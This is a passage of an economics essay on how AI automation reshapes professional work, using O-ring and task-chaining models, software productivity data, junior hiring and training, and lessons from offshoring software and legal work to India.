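Firms can also use the freed time to produce more. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* quotes Dario Amodei as saying in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". If AI did its 90 percent instantly, each worker could produce ten times as much. Everyone would keep their job only if clients wanted ten times as much work.

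The same tool can destroy jobs in one market and create them in another, depending partly on how much more work clients want when the price falls. Suppose a firm with ten developers becomes 2.2 times as productive and cuts its price in proportion. If demand responds weakly, with a price elasticity of 0.5, sales grow about 1.5-fold and the firm needs only seven developers. If the elasticity is 1.5, sales more than triple and the firm needs 15.

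### When one weak step spoils the whole

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory after the seal in 1993. In the O-ring model, the quality of a product depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin a lot of good work.

Suppose a lawsuit takes ten steps to prepare and file, a lawyer does each one properly 99 percent of the time, and a failure at any step ruins the result. The lawyer then succeeds at the whole job 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, of the time. If the firm gives one step to a cheap machine that gets it right 80 percent of the time, the chance of success falls to 0.99⁹ × 0.80, or about 73 percent. The average reliability of the ten steps falls only from 99 to 97.1 percent, which greatly understates the damage.

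By the same arithmetic, a machine can make a job more reliable. If an overworked junior gets one step right 80 percent of the time, replacing them at that step with a machine that gets it right 99 percent of the time raises the success rate of the whole job from 73 percent to 90.

The model underestimates success where people notice each other's mistakes. If someone at a later step fixes half of the machine's failures, the overall success rate is about 82 percent. The model also fits some work badly. A reviewer who misses one email in a million usually hasn't spoiled the rest of the review, so adding up the results of separate tasks works fairly well there.

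### What people do with the freed time

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Since the qualities of the tasks multiply, each improvement also makes the other tasks more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

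This example uses Imas's formulas for the model. Suppose a job has four equally important tasks, and doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. The worker's output is worth $1,000 a day. A machine can do any of the tasks as well as the worker did before.

If the machine does one task, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, and output rises by a factor of (4/3)³, to $2,370. If it does two, the worker has twice the original time for each of the other two, and output rises by a factor of 2 × 2, to $4,000.

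| Tasks the machine does | Value of a day's output | Value of 1 percent more of the worker's time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $40 |
| One | $2,370 | $71 |
| Two | $4,000 | $80 |
| Three | $4,000 | $40 |
| All four | $1,000 | nothing |

The middle column shows why firms may have to automate tasks in bundles. Automating one task adds $1,370 a day, and automating a second adds another $1,630. If automating each task costs $1,450 a day, including set-up and checking, a firm loses $80 a day by automating one but gains $100 a day by automating both. A firm that tries one tool at a time could wrongly conclude that none is worth having.

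The last column shows how pay can rise. With two tasks automated, the worker's time is worth twice as much to the employer, because the remaining tasks now limit a much more valuable product. Whether the worker gets a raise also depends on how many other people can do those tasks.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) found that computers automated routine tasks for both accounting clerks and inventory clerks but had opposite effects on the two jobs. Accounting clerks lost the simpler part of their work, such as routine bookkeeping, so the job became harder to enter and better paid, and fewer people did it. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work, so more people could do the job and it paid less. A lawyer who stops proofreading and spends the time on strategy may be in the same position as the accounting clerk. If AI supplies the strategy and the lawyer only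 files the papers, the lawyer is more like the inventory clerk.

The gains in the four-task example are unrealistically large, because twice the time rarely makes a contract twice as good. If quality means reliability, it can't exceed 100 percent. If a machine did five of the ten steps in the lawsuit at 99 percent reliability each, and the lawyer used the freed time to do the other five perfectly, the overall success rate would rise only from 90 to 95 percent. Being able to focus on fewer tasks matters most when people are badly short of time, as a public defender with a hundred open cases probably is.

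Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure measures overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. That follows from their model, but they would need data on actual jobs to show how common such dependence is.

### Runs of machine work with a single check

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies the order in which people do the steps of a job. Its example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI can do the middle three steps in a row, and the data scientist then checks only the report. The paper calls such a run of machine steps a chain.

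Chains can save a lot of checking time. Suppose a junior lawyer has to find cases, pick the ones that apply, and write a memo. If the lawyer gives any one step to AI, each attempt takes 20 minutes of instructing and checking, and 90 percent of attempts succeed. Repeating a step until it succeeds therefore takes 20 / 0.9, or about 22 minutes on average. The lawyer can pick the relevant cases by hand in ten minutes, so it seems sensible not to use AI for that step. The whole job then takes 22 + 10 + 22, or about 54 minutes.

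But if the AI does all three steps in a row, the lawyer checks only the finished memo. All three steps succeed 73 percent of the time (0.9³), so the average time is 20 / 0.73, or about 27 minutes. The firm should let the AI pick the cases, even though the lawyer is faster at that step alone, because stopping for the lawyer to do it adds a check.

This is also why steady progress in AI could have almost no effect on a lawyer's day for a while and then change it abruptly. Suppose the AI is still bad at picking cases. If its success rate on that step rises from 20 to 40 percent, nothing changes, because the lawyer still does better by hand. Above about 45 percent, the firm should hand all three steps to the AI at once, and by 90 percent the work takes half the time.

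In the model, checking the final product takes the same effort however many steps the AI has done. This assumption is often too optimistic in law. A memo can read well even if it omits the most important case, and the lawyer may have to repeat much of the search to notice the omission. If checking the memo takes 40 minutes instead of 20, the chain takes 55 minutes on average and saves no time.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues also tested the idea by combining a US government database of job tasks with ratings of AI exposure and records of how people use Anthropic's models. Steps done by AI tended to occur next to each other. AI was also more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it did the neighbouring steps, and it was used less in jobs whose exposed steps were scattered. This supports the model, though GPT ordered the steps in each job, and errors in that order could affect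 the results.

Over a longer period, firms can also redefine the jobs themselves. Where three specialists used to pass work to each other, one person might now oversee the whole chain, and that person may need less skill than the specialists did.

### When the last bottleneck goes

Both models explain why people can keep their jobs while AI does most of the work, but neither implies that this will last. In the four-task example, an extra hour of the worker's time is worth most when the machine does two tasks and nothing when it does all four. The last task is hard to automate because the worker now spends all day on it and does it four times as well as before. If the machine can match that, the firm no longer needs the worker.

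The firm also saves the salary only when the last task is automated. Imas imagines a $10 million investment that would automate one task. If 19 other tasks remain, the firm still has to employ someone to do them, but if it is the last task, the firm saves the whole wage bill. So firms may have little incentive to finish automating a job until they are close to the end, when the incentive becomes very strong. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that professionals will become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose that value.

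The same can happen with chains of steps. If AI can do everything except one step in the middle of a job, a person has to check the AI's work before that step, do the step, and check the AI's work after it. Once AI can do the middle step, the two chains join and one check may be enough. Demirer, Horton and colleagues give the example of tutoring. AI helps little with a tutor's preparation because it is so mixed up with talking to the student, but an AI tutor might eventually do the whole job.

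Autor (2026) argues in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that the value of people's work can grow along with total output while some tasks still need them, but that if AI could do every task in the economy, an hour of human work would be worth only the computing it saves. A brief that takes a lawyer twenty hours needs between $4 and $400 of computing. If AI could do all of it, including the checking, the lawyer's time on the brief would be worth between 20 cents and $20 an hour.

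It is hard to tell when the last bottleneck has gone, because a list of tasks may leave some out. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Willison (2025), pointed out that the number of radiologists was growing even though there was no known task at which they beat AI. He suspects that people readily see other people's jobs as lists of tasks because they don't know those jobs well. But radiologists' jobs may be safe only until hospitals and regulators change their rules.

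### More code, and slightly more software

The best evidence on how savings add up comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI with similar developers a year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

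Autocomplete raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside developers brought the increase to about 140 percent, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180 percent. The table shows the combined effect of all three tools on each stage of the work.

| What the developer produces | Amount after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with no AI |
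|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30 percent more software. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a release, and these steps didn't speed up nearly as much.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without more human effort to go with it. At higher values, one can partly replace the other. Autor's slides include a formula by the economists Jones and Tonetti for what happens if AI makes one input infinitely productive and the other inputs stay the same:

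increase in output = (1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here c is that input's share of the cost and σ is the elasticity. If writing code were 60 percent of the cost of software, an elasticity of 0.25 would limit output to 1.36 times its old level, even with unlimited free code. This figure is only a rough guide, since the study's model has several stages. But it is far below the 2.5-fold limit for the 40-hour week, which rests on the assumption that people could move all their freed time to the rest of the job.

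The number of releases is an imperfect measure because each release may contain more than before. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Still, users don't seem to have gained much either. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces that the study examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't. Either many of the new apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

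These bottlenecks seem to remain even at AI companies, which might be expected to remove them first. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of its AI research and development as a whole, although AI had automated some parts. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). That figure doesn't show how much time the person spent, because it counts a change the same way whether an engineer typed one sentence or rewrote half the code.

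The other 12 percent of changes needed no human involvement, and that share could grow quickly. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview about new products is weaker evidence than the October assessment, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making the whole process much faster.

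Automation can be uneven within one job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs and complete 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. But they fail at 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs its models. An engineer who does all three kinds of work can hand over most of the monitoring but still has much of the other work to do.

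### Juniors and seniors in the job market

So far, the evidence that AI is harming employment mostly concerns beginners. If people were already losing their jobs to AI in large numbers, employment should be falling among experienced workers too. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no comparable loss across the workforce.

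Their earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that by July 2025 the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. That fits the idea that AI replaces the tasks firms give to beginners and makes experienced people more useful. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, both of which would hurt new applicants most.

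Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in other occupations, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something other than AI was at least partly responsible.

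AI could be widening the gap between juniors and seniors even where it replaces nobody. By the end of 2024, AI was helping write about a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Less experienced programmers used it most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, found that GitHub's autocomplete tool helped senior developers code more productively. Juniors instead created more valuable projects, perhaps because good code is no longer proof of its author's talent. Both studies cover tools much weaker than today's agents.

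Hiring figures for lawyers show little sign of a collapse, but they are old. The National Association for Law Placement found that about 93 percent of American law graduates of 2024 had a job ten months later, one of the highest rates it has recorded. Large firms usually recruit students about two years before they start, so most of their offers to this class came before AI could do much of a junior's work. If firms have since decided they need fewer juniors, graduate employment may not reflect it for another year or two.

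### How juniors become experts

Junior lawyers traditionally learn by reading documents, researching cases and writing first drafts, and junior developers learn by fixing small bugs and writing simple features. AI is good at much of this work, so a firm that automates it may also remove the practice that turned its juniors into experts. Autor asks whether people can acquire judgement "without the sweat equity of grunt work".

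A firm can have good reason to stop training people even when the profession needs them. Suppose training a junior lawyer costs a firm $100,000, but the junior's routine work earns back $60,000, so the net cost is $40,000. Once trained, the lawyer is worth $150,000 more than their pay to whichever firm employs them. If half of trained lawyers leave for another firm, the firm that trained them can expect to gain $75,000 per lawyer, so training is worth the $40,000 net cost.

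Now AI does the routine work for almost nothing. The firm no longer earns back the $60,000, so training a junior costs $100,000 for an expected return of $75,000. A sensible firm stops training juniors and hopes to hire experts whose training another firm has paid for. But firms as a group lose $50,000 for every junior that nobody trains.

The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession takes in 1,000 people a year, who need ten years to become experts and then work for another 30. It has 30,000 experts. If it cuts its intake to 700 a year, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, then falls by 300 a year. Twenty years after the cut, the profession has 10 percent fewer experts.

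AI will change enormously in that time. If it can soon do the experts' work too, a shortage of human experts will hardly matter to clients. If firms find within a few years that they still need experts, they can start hiring juniors again before much harm is done. The training problem is worst if AI can do juniors' work but can't do seniors' work for decades. That is possible, but the recent pace of progress makes it look less likely than it did a few years ago.

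It is also easy to exaggerate how much people learn from routine work. David Lola probably learned little about law from reviewing documents. Juniors also do work that AI hasn't taken over, such as investigating facts. They may learn more from interviewing a witness than from another week of document review.

AI can help juniors do better work, as the trials with law students showed, but that doesn't mean they learn more. Autor's slides describe an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) with 453 professionals who did short writing tasks. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 minutes to 17 and raised their grades. But a third of the people with ChatGPT said they had submitted its text unedited. Those who edited it spent about three minutes on average doing so, with no visible effect on their grades. People who paste in an answer get very little practice at writing one, though the experiment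 didn't measure learning.

Simulated practice could replace some of what juniors lose. Pilots train for engine failures in a simulator because practicing with real ones would be too dangerous. AI could play a difficult client or an opposing lawyer, so a junior lawyer could negotiate fifty settlements in a month instead of watching two. A junior developer could repair a deliberately broken copy of a payment system without risk to customers. The step-by-step medical cases that Microsoft used to test its AI would also make good exercises for doctors.

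Simulation works best where someone can say afterwards what the right decision was. It is less useful for learning what a particular client really wants, or for getting used to being responsible when a mistake means someone loses their house. Firms could teach these things by letting juniors sit in on real work, but then they have to pay for hours they can't bill.

Some firms already pay for training time. Ropes & Gray, a large American law firm, lets first-year lawyers spend about 20 percent of their 1,900-hour annual target, or roughly 400 hours, learning to use AI, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). The hours count towards the target, but clients don't pay for them. If the firm could otherwise have sold that time at Clio's average rate of $362 an hour, it would be giving up about $145,000 in revenue per lawyer.

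The programme teaches people to use AI, but a lawyer also has to learn when the AI's legal advice is wrong. A firm could use the same arrangement to teach this, for example by having juniors draft a contract before they see the AI's version. It would still risk losing them to a competitor that spent nothing on training. Professions can reduce this problem by making every firm contribute, or by requiring supervised experience for a licence, as medicine does with its residencies. Law already has licensing bodies that could impose such a rule, but software has no equivalent, so its employers would have to agree among themselves or pay experienced developers enough to stay.

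## What outsourcing showed about buying the same work more cheaply

The cost argument is older than language models. From the 1990s, firms in India offered American and European companies capable programmers, and later lawyers, at a fraction of the wage at home. If companies had decided on price alone, they would have sent most of this work abroad long ago.

Outsourcing moves work to another firm, and offshoring moves it to another country. *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009) gives examples from banking. JP Morgan Chase offshores work without outsourcing it when staff in its own office in India analyse securities. Citigroup outsources work without offshoring it when it hires another American company to run a call centre in South Dakota. A company that hires an Indian firm to write its software does both.

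### The jobs that stayed

In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs were "offshorable", depending on how broadly he defined the term. He scored each occupation mainly on whether the work must be done in a particular place and whether someone abroad could deliver it with little loss of quality. Data-entry workers scored 100, bookkeepers 84 and childcare workers 0. Programmers ranked high, because skilled work can be sent over the internet as easily as routine work. Other economists' estimates ranged from 11 to 38 percent.

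Blinder and Krueger call a job offshorable if it could in principle move abroad, whether or not it ever does. But Blinder warned that tens of millions more Americans would start to feel the insecurity that factory workers already felt.

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) compared Blinder's offshorability scores with job growth in 414 occupations over the following decade and found no relationship. According to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*, Ozimek had data on 26 of the occupations Blinder considered highly offshorable. Fifteen grew and 11 shrank, and the 26 together lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next most offshorable group gained more than 1.5 million.

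The one change in the offshorable occupations was that many more people in them now worked from home. Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, a website for hiring remote freelancers, so this conclusion suited his employer. However, the job counts come from the Census Bureau.

A bigger weakness is that the comparison can't show how many jobs these occupations would have had without offshoring. Demand for software grew so much that companies could hire more programmers both at home and abroad. Offshoring did become a large industry. India's five biggest IT firms employ more than a million people, according to an analyst quoted in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026). The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026).

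So the price difference led buyers to outsource a lot of work, but far less than it seemed to justify, partly because they didn't save the whole difference.

### Where the wage saving went

Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, studied six projects at a large German bank. They cite earlier research in which successful offshore projects saved 20 to 50 percent, but about half of all projects saved nothing or cost more than before. To find out why, they interviewed 27 people at the bank and its Indian suppliers about the work the bank still had to do itself.

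They found four kinds of extra cost. The bank's staff had to write much more detailed specifications than they would have given a colleague, and sometimes design parts of the software too. They also had to teach the supplier's developers how the bank and its systems worked, coordinate the two teams, and check what the supplier delivered.

Nobody at the bank had recorded the hours its staff spent on any of this, so Dibbern and colleagues could only rate the costs as low, medium or high, based on the interviews.

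| What the supplier did | Knowledge of the bank required | Cost of specifying and teaching | Cost of coordinating and checking | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild part of the current-account system | High | High | Low to medium | High |
| Build a billing system for corporate payments | High | Medium | High | High |
| Maintain an old payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
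| Maintain a heavily customised payment package | Medium | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| Build a website showing market information | Low to medium | Medium | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| Maintain two systems for corporate customers | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The current-account system was more than 25 years old and contained business rules that even the bank's business staff had forgotten. The bank had planned for the supplier to do 60 percent of the work, but according to one manager, the bank ended up doing 70 percent itself.

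Suppose the supplier charged a third of what the same work would have cost at the bank. Under the original plan, the bank would do 40 percent of the work and pay the supplier a fixed fee for the other 60 percent. The fee would equal 20 percent of the cost of doing everything in-house, so the bank would save 40 percent. If the bank ends up doing 70 percent of the work and still owes the fee, it spends 90 percent of the in-house cost. The saving falls by three quarters, to 10 percent, even though the supplier charges no more than it promised.

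On the billing system, the manager said that coordinating the Indian staff who came to Germany took three more people and could easily add €600,000 to the cost. The supplier had six people on the project, so each of them would have to save the bank €100,000 before it gained anything. The bank eventually took back everything except the programming.

Checking the supplier's work could be just as wasteful. One manager on the current-account project said the bank was doing its own technical implementation, which it wasn't supposed to need, just to judge whether the supplier's solution was right.

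The website was much easier, because a developer could build it without knowing how the bank calculated the rates on display. Developers needed to know more about the bank to build the systems for corporate customers, but the supplier's project leader and a colleague had already worked on other projects there.

Staff turnover added to the extra costs on most of the other projects, because the bank had to teach a replacement from the beginning whenever a developer left. But the current-account project had low turnover and still had high extra costs, so keeping the same people wasn't enough to avoid them. Dibbern and colleagues found no extra costs from time zones. Physical distance did add costs, because people found complicated problems much easier to explain in person, and the bank had to fly some of its own staff to India.

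All six projects came from one bank, and the researchers chose some that had gone well and some that had gone badly, so the sample can't show how often offshoring fails. It is more useful for showing why costs differ. Offshoring was cheapest when the supplier needed to know little about the client or already had the knowledge it needed.

### Why managers expected to save more

*Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring* (Larsen, Manning and Pedersen, 2013) gives a broader picture than a study of one bank can. It uses a survey of 183 American and European companies about 531 projects to compare the savings managers expected with the savings they achieved, both as a share of total costs.

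On average, projects saved 6.7 percentage points less than expected. Just over half met expectations exactly, so the rest fell short by about 14 points on average. About one project in five fell short by more than ten points. Larsen and colleagues left out the few projects that saved more than expected, so the true average shortfall was somewhat smaller.

If a manager expects to save 30 percent and saves 23, the project is disappointing but still worthwhile. Such results help balance the stories of offshoring disasters. However, the companies reported these figures themselves, and a company like the German bank, which didn't record its own staff's time, could easily report a saving it never made.

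Larsen and colleagues blame much of the error on complexity. Splitting work among teams creates connections that somebody has to manage, and their number grows faster than the number of teams. Three teams have three pairs that may need to coordinate, while six teams have 15. A manager can see the supplier's hourly rate in the contract, but the cost of meetings between those pairs doesn't appear on any invoice.

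For outsourced work, the error was larger when the task was more complex and smaller for standardised services that many suppliers offer. Outsourced projects fell short of expected savings by 7.9 points, compared with 5.3 for projects in a company's own foreign offices. Both saved about the same amount, but managers had expected more from outsourcing.

Experience reduced the error on complicated projects, though the evidence was weak for outsourced ones. Even with all the factors Larsen and colleagues measured, their model explained only a fifth of the variation among outsourced projects. Companies also have to track their costs to learn from experience. At the German bank, one project manager said nobody had looked at the original business case again.

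### When the contract can't describe quality

The bank's suppliers mostly wanted to do good work. A buyer has a different problem when the supplier can make more money by doing worse work. The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a model of this problem in 1997 and applied it to private prisons.

In the model, a contractor provides a service for a fixed price. The contract covers the basic service but can't describe every aspect of quality. The contractor can look for ways to cut costs, some of which harm quality, and for ways to improve quality. It keeps everything it saves by cutting costs, but it has to negotiate with the buyer to get paid for an improvement, so it receives only part of the improvement's value.

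Suppose a supplier maintains a company's payroll program for a fixed fee. The supplier can save $100,000 by replacing two experienced developers with recent graduates. The program still passes its tests, but the code gradually becomes harder to change, which will cost the client $150,000 when the program next needs major changes. The supplier makes the switch because it gains $100,000, although the two companies together lose $50,000.

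The supplier could also spend $60,000 reorganising the code, which would save the client $100,000 on future changes. If the two can't describe this work well enough to agree on a price in advance, the supplier has to do it first and bargain afterwards. An equal split of the saving would give the supplier $50,000, leaving it with a $10,000 loss, so it leaves the code alone.

An employee on a salary gains little from either change. The model therefore predicts that employees will do less harm by cutting costs, but will also put less effort into looking for savings and improvements. Outsourcing works best when cutting costs does little hidden damage. If using graduates harmed the client by only $20,000, the switch would leave $80,000 for the two companies to share, and competition between suppliers would give the client some of that through a lower fee. Refuse collection suits outsourcing because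 anyone can see whether the bins have been emptied.

Software is somewhere in between. A client can write tests and response times into the contract, but it will struggle to define code that will still be easy to change in five years. Legal work is often even harder to specify. A lawyer on a fixed fee can save two hours by reusing an old liability clause, whose flaws may stay hidden for years.

Dibbern and colleagues found only limited support for this kind of explanation at the German bank. The suppliers' developers were motivated, and the software was poor mainly because they didn't understand what the bank needed. But the bank often complained that it got inexperienced people, many of them straight from university. One supplier said openly that, much as in the payroll example, it started projects with its experts and moved them on once they had built a local team.

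The two problems need different remedies. A client can discourage harmful cost-cutting by paying for results or promising more work to a supplier that performs well. Neither will help a supplier that is already doing its best but doesn't know the client's business.

### What happened in law

Outsourcing firms also tried to move legal work abroad, as they had with software. In the 2000s, a business called legal process outsourcing developed, in which lawyers in India and elsewhere worked for American and British clients. They reviewed documents for lawsuits, summarised contracts, searched for patents and earlier cases, and prepared standard drafts. The business became respectable enough that Thomson Reuters, a large legal publisher, bought one of the best-known firms, Pangea3, in 2010.

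These tasks are a lot like the German bank's website. A supervising lawyer can write instructions once and apply them to thousands of documents, and the person reading the documents doesn't need to know much about the client. Lawyers outsourced much less of their work advising clients, negotiating and appearing in court. Licensing rules were part of the reason, since a lawyer in India generally can't represent a client in an American court. But American lawyers also rarely had someone in India plan the strategy for a case, which the rules didn't prevent.

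After about a decade of outsourcing, document review, drafting and legal research still made up 9.6 percent of the hours on the large law firms' invoices that Remus and Levy studied. Strategy, court work, advice and negotiation made up 54.7 percent. The invoices don't show how much review had already moved elsewhere, but sending all the remaining review, drafting and research abroad would have left more than 90 percent of the hours at the firms.

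Indian reviewers also had cheap competition in America, both from lawyers such as David Lola and from review software.

A lawsuit against the law firm McDermott Will & Emery shows what can go wrong with this kind of work even when it stays in the country. McDermott's client, J-M Manufacturing, was defending itself against claims that it had sold substandard plastic pipe to public bodies. It had to hand over many documents but could withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. McDermott used temporary contract lawyers to help find those communications.

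In 2011 J-M sued McDermott for malpractice. It alleged that the firm had handed over about 3,900 confidential documents among some 250,000, and had failed to supervise the contract lawyers properly.

If the numbers are right, about 1.6 percent of the documents handed over should have stayed private. That error rate would be excellent in a search for relevant emails, but it didn't help J-M much, because the opposing lawyers can't forget a confidential email once they have read it.

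A better check would also have been cheap. Errors affected 1.6 percent of the documents, so a random sample of 300 would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one. A lawyer reading one document a minute could have checked the sample in five hours. J-M's complaint is therefore a better reason to check cheap work than to refuse to buy it.

J-M sued the firm it had hired, not the temporary lawyers who read the documents. Lawyers have a duty to supervise the people they use, so a firm that hires cheaper labour is still responsible for the result.

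### How far the comparison holds for AI

A company that gives work to an AI agent still has to explain what it wants, check the result and answer to its own customers if the work is wrong. The manager of the old payment platform at the German bank estimated that 60 percent of the necessary knowledge was written down and the rest was in people's heads. An agent can read the written part in minutes, but somebody still has to supply the rest.

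AI may be better than the bank's suppliers at recovering the old system's business rules, which is an important part of this work. The bank had expected the current-account supplier to do this with its own software tools, but the supplier depended heavily on the bank's help. Today's models are much better at reading code, so they could probably recover many of the forgotten rules. But the code alone wouldn't show which rules the bank wanted to keep.

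The bank's staff also complained that the supplier's developers rarely said when they hadn't understood something. One team worked on a document for a long time before anyone noticed that the work was going in completely the wrong direction. To prevent this, the bank made the developers explain the task back before they continued. AI agents can also misunderstand a vague request and produce something that looks finished, and a buyer can ask them to explain the task back too.

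Speed makes such misunderstandings much less expensive. If six developers spend a month on the wrong design, the client has paid for six months of work and lost a month. If an agent spends an hour on the same design, the client can correct the instructions and have a new version that afternoon. A client who can't describe what it wants in advance may still recognise it in the third version. This weakens the argument that cheap labour is useless without a perfect specification.

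Agents don't resign either, and a company can write down what it has taught one and give the notes to a thousand others. It has to keep the notes up to date, because an agent without them may know no more about the company than a new employee. The AI company may also replace the model behind the agents with one that behaves differently. Time zones caused the bank no measurable trouble, so avoiding them is a smaller benefit than it sounds.

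The biggest difference between outsourcing and AI is price. Suppose a project costs $1 million in-house, $350,000 from a supplier abroad, and $20,000 in computing with AI. The table adds the client's own costs for specifying, teaching, coordinating and checking, which are assumed to be the same in both cases.

| Client's extra costs | Total with a supplier abroad | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $450,000 | $120,000 |
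| $300,000 | $650,000 | $320,000 |
| $700,000 | $1,050,000 | $720,000 |

In the middle row, the AI's work is 17.5 times cheaper than the supplier's, but the whole project still costs about half as much. In the bottom row, outsourcing loses money, while AI still saves 28 percent. An offshore project's failure is therefore weak evidence that AI would fail at the same work. AI can save money even when the client has to do far more of the work itself than it would accept with a human supplier.

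The client's costs may differ between using a supplier and using AI. At a good supplier, experienced people check their own work before they deliver it. If AI leaves all the checking to the client, the extra costs could be much higher than with a supplier.

The problem Hart, Shleifer and Vishny described can also arise when a supplier uses AI. A software or law firm on a fixed fee saves money if it skips checking the AI's work, and when producing that work costs almost nothing, checking is most of the remaining cost it can cut.

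### What AI is doing to the outsourcing industry

If AI can replace cheap human labour anywhere, it should be able to do so in call centres. Most of the work is already done remotely, and companies moved it abroad mainly to save money. Sam Altman has said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

Contact centres and related businesses in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to industry figures reported by The Straits Times. The wider outsourcing industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. Reaching that would take growth of about 4 percent a year, close to the 3.7 percent the industry achieved in 2025, so the old target may simply have been too ambitious.

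The number of call-centre workers worldwide is falling. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts it 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. From 2009 until those eight quarters, it had never fallen year over year.

The decline started in rich countries, which may explain why the Philippine industry kept growing. A company that cuts its American call centre can give the easy calls to a chatbot and send the difficult ones to Manila. The Philippine figures come from the industry's own association and cover only 2025, so they may miss a more recent slowdown.

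Revelio Labs has some evidence that AI caused at least part of the decline. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other office work. After ChatGPT appeared, it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. Even so, a drop of about 2 percent a year is slow for an industry whose work AI companies have specifically targeted.

AI also helps the workers it competes with. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer-support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved the most. A call centre with that gain needs 13 percent fewer people to handle the same number of problems, or 15 percent more problems to keep everyone busy. Fortune (2026) describes how AI could bring in that extra business by removing language barriers. When eBay introduced automatic translation, international exports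 through the site rose 17.5 percent. A professional in a rich country may therefore face competition from someone abroad who uses AI, as well as from AI alone.

In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the people who left call centres went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into better-paid work such as technical support or software.

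India's IT firms are a closer comparison for software engineers. The five largest added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Das. The earlier figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of them, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. An analyst quoted by Das expects the five to add fewer than 40,000 people over the full year, which would still be the lowest of the decade. Recent graduates made up 60 to 65 percent of the net new hires, so these firms are still recruiting beginners.

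Their sales look weaker than their hiring. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) describes a report by the bank BNP Paribas on 15 Indian IT firms. Excluding acquisitions, the firms' revenue in the year to March 2027 will probably be lower than the year before. Clients know that AI makes the firms more productive, so they are demanding lower prices. The firms' shares had fallen about 23 percent in 2026 before the firms announced their latest results.

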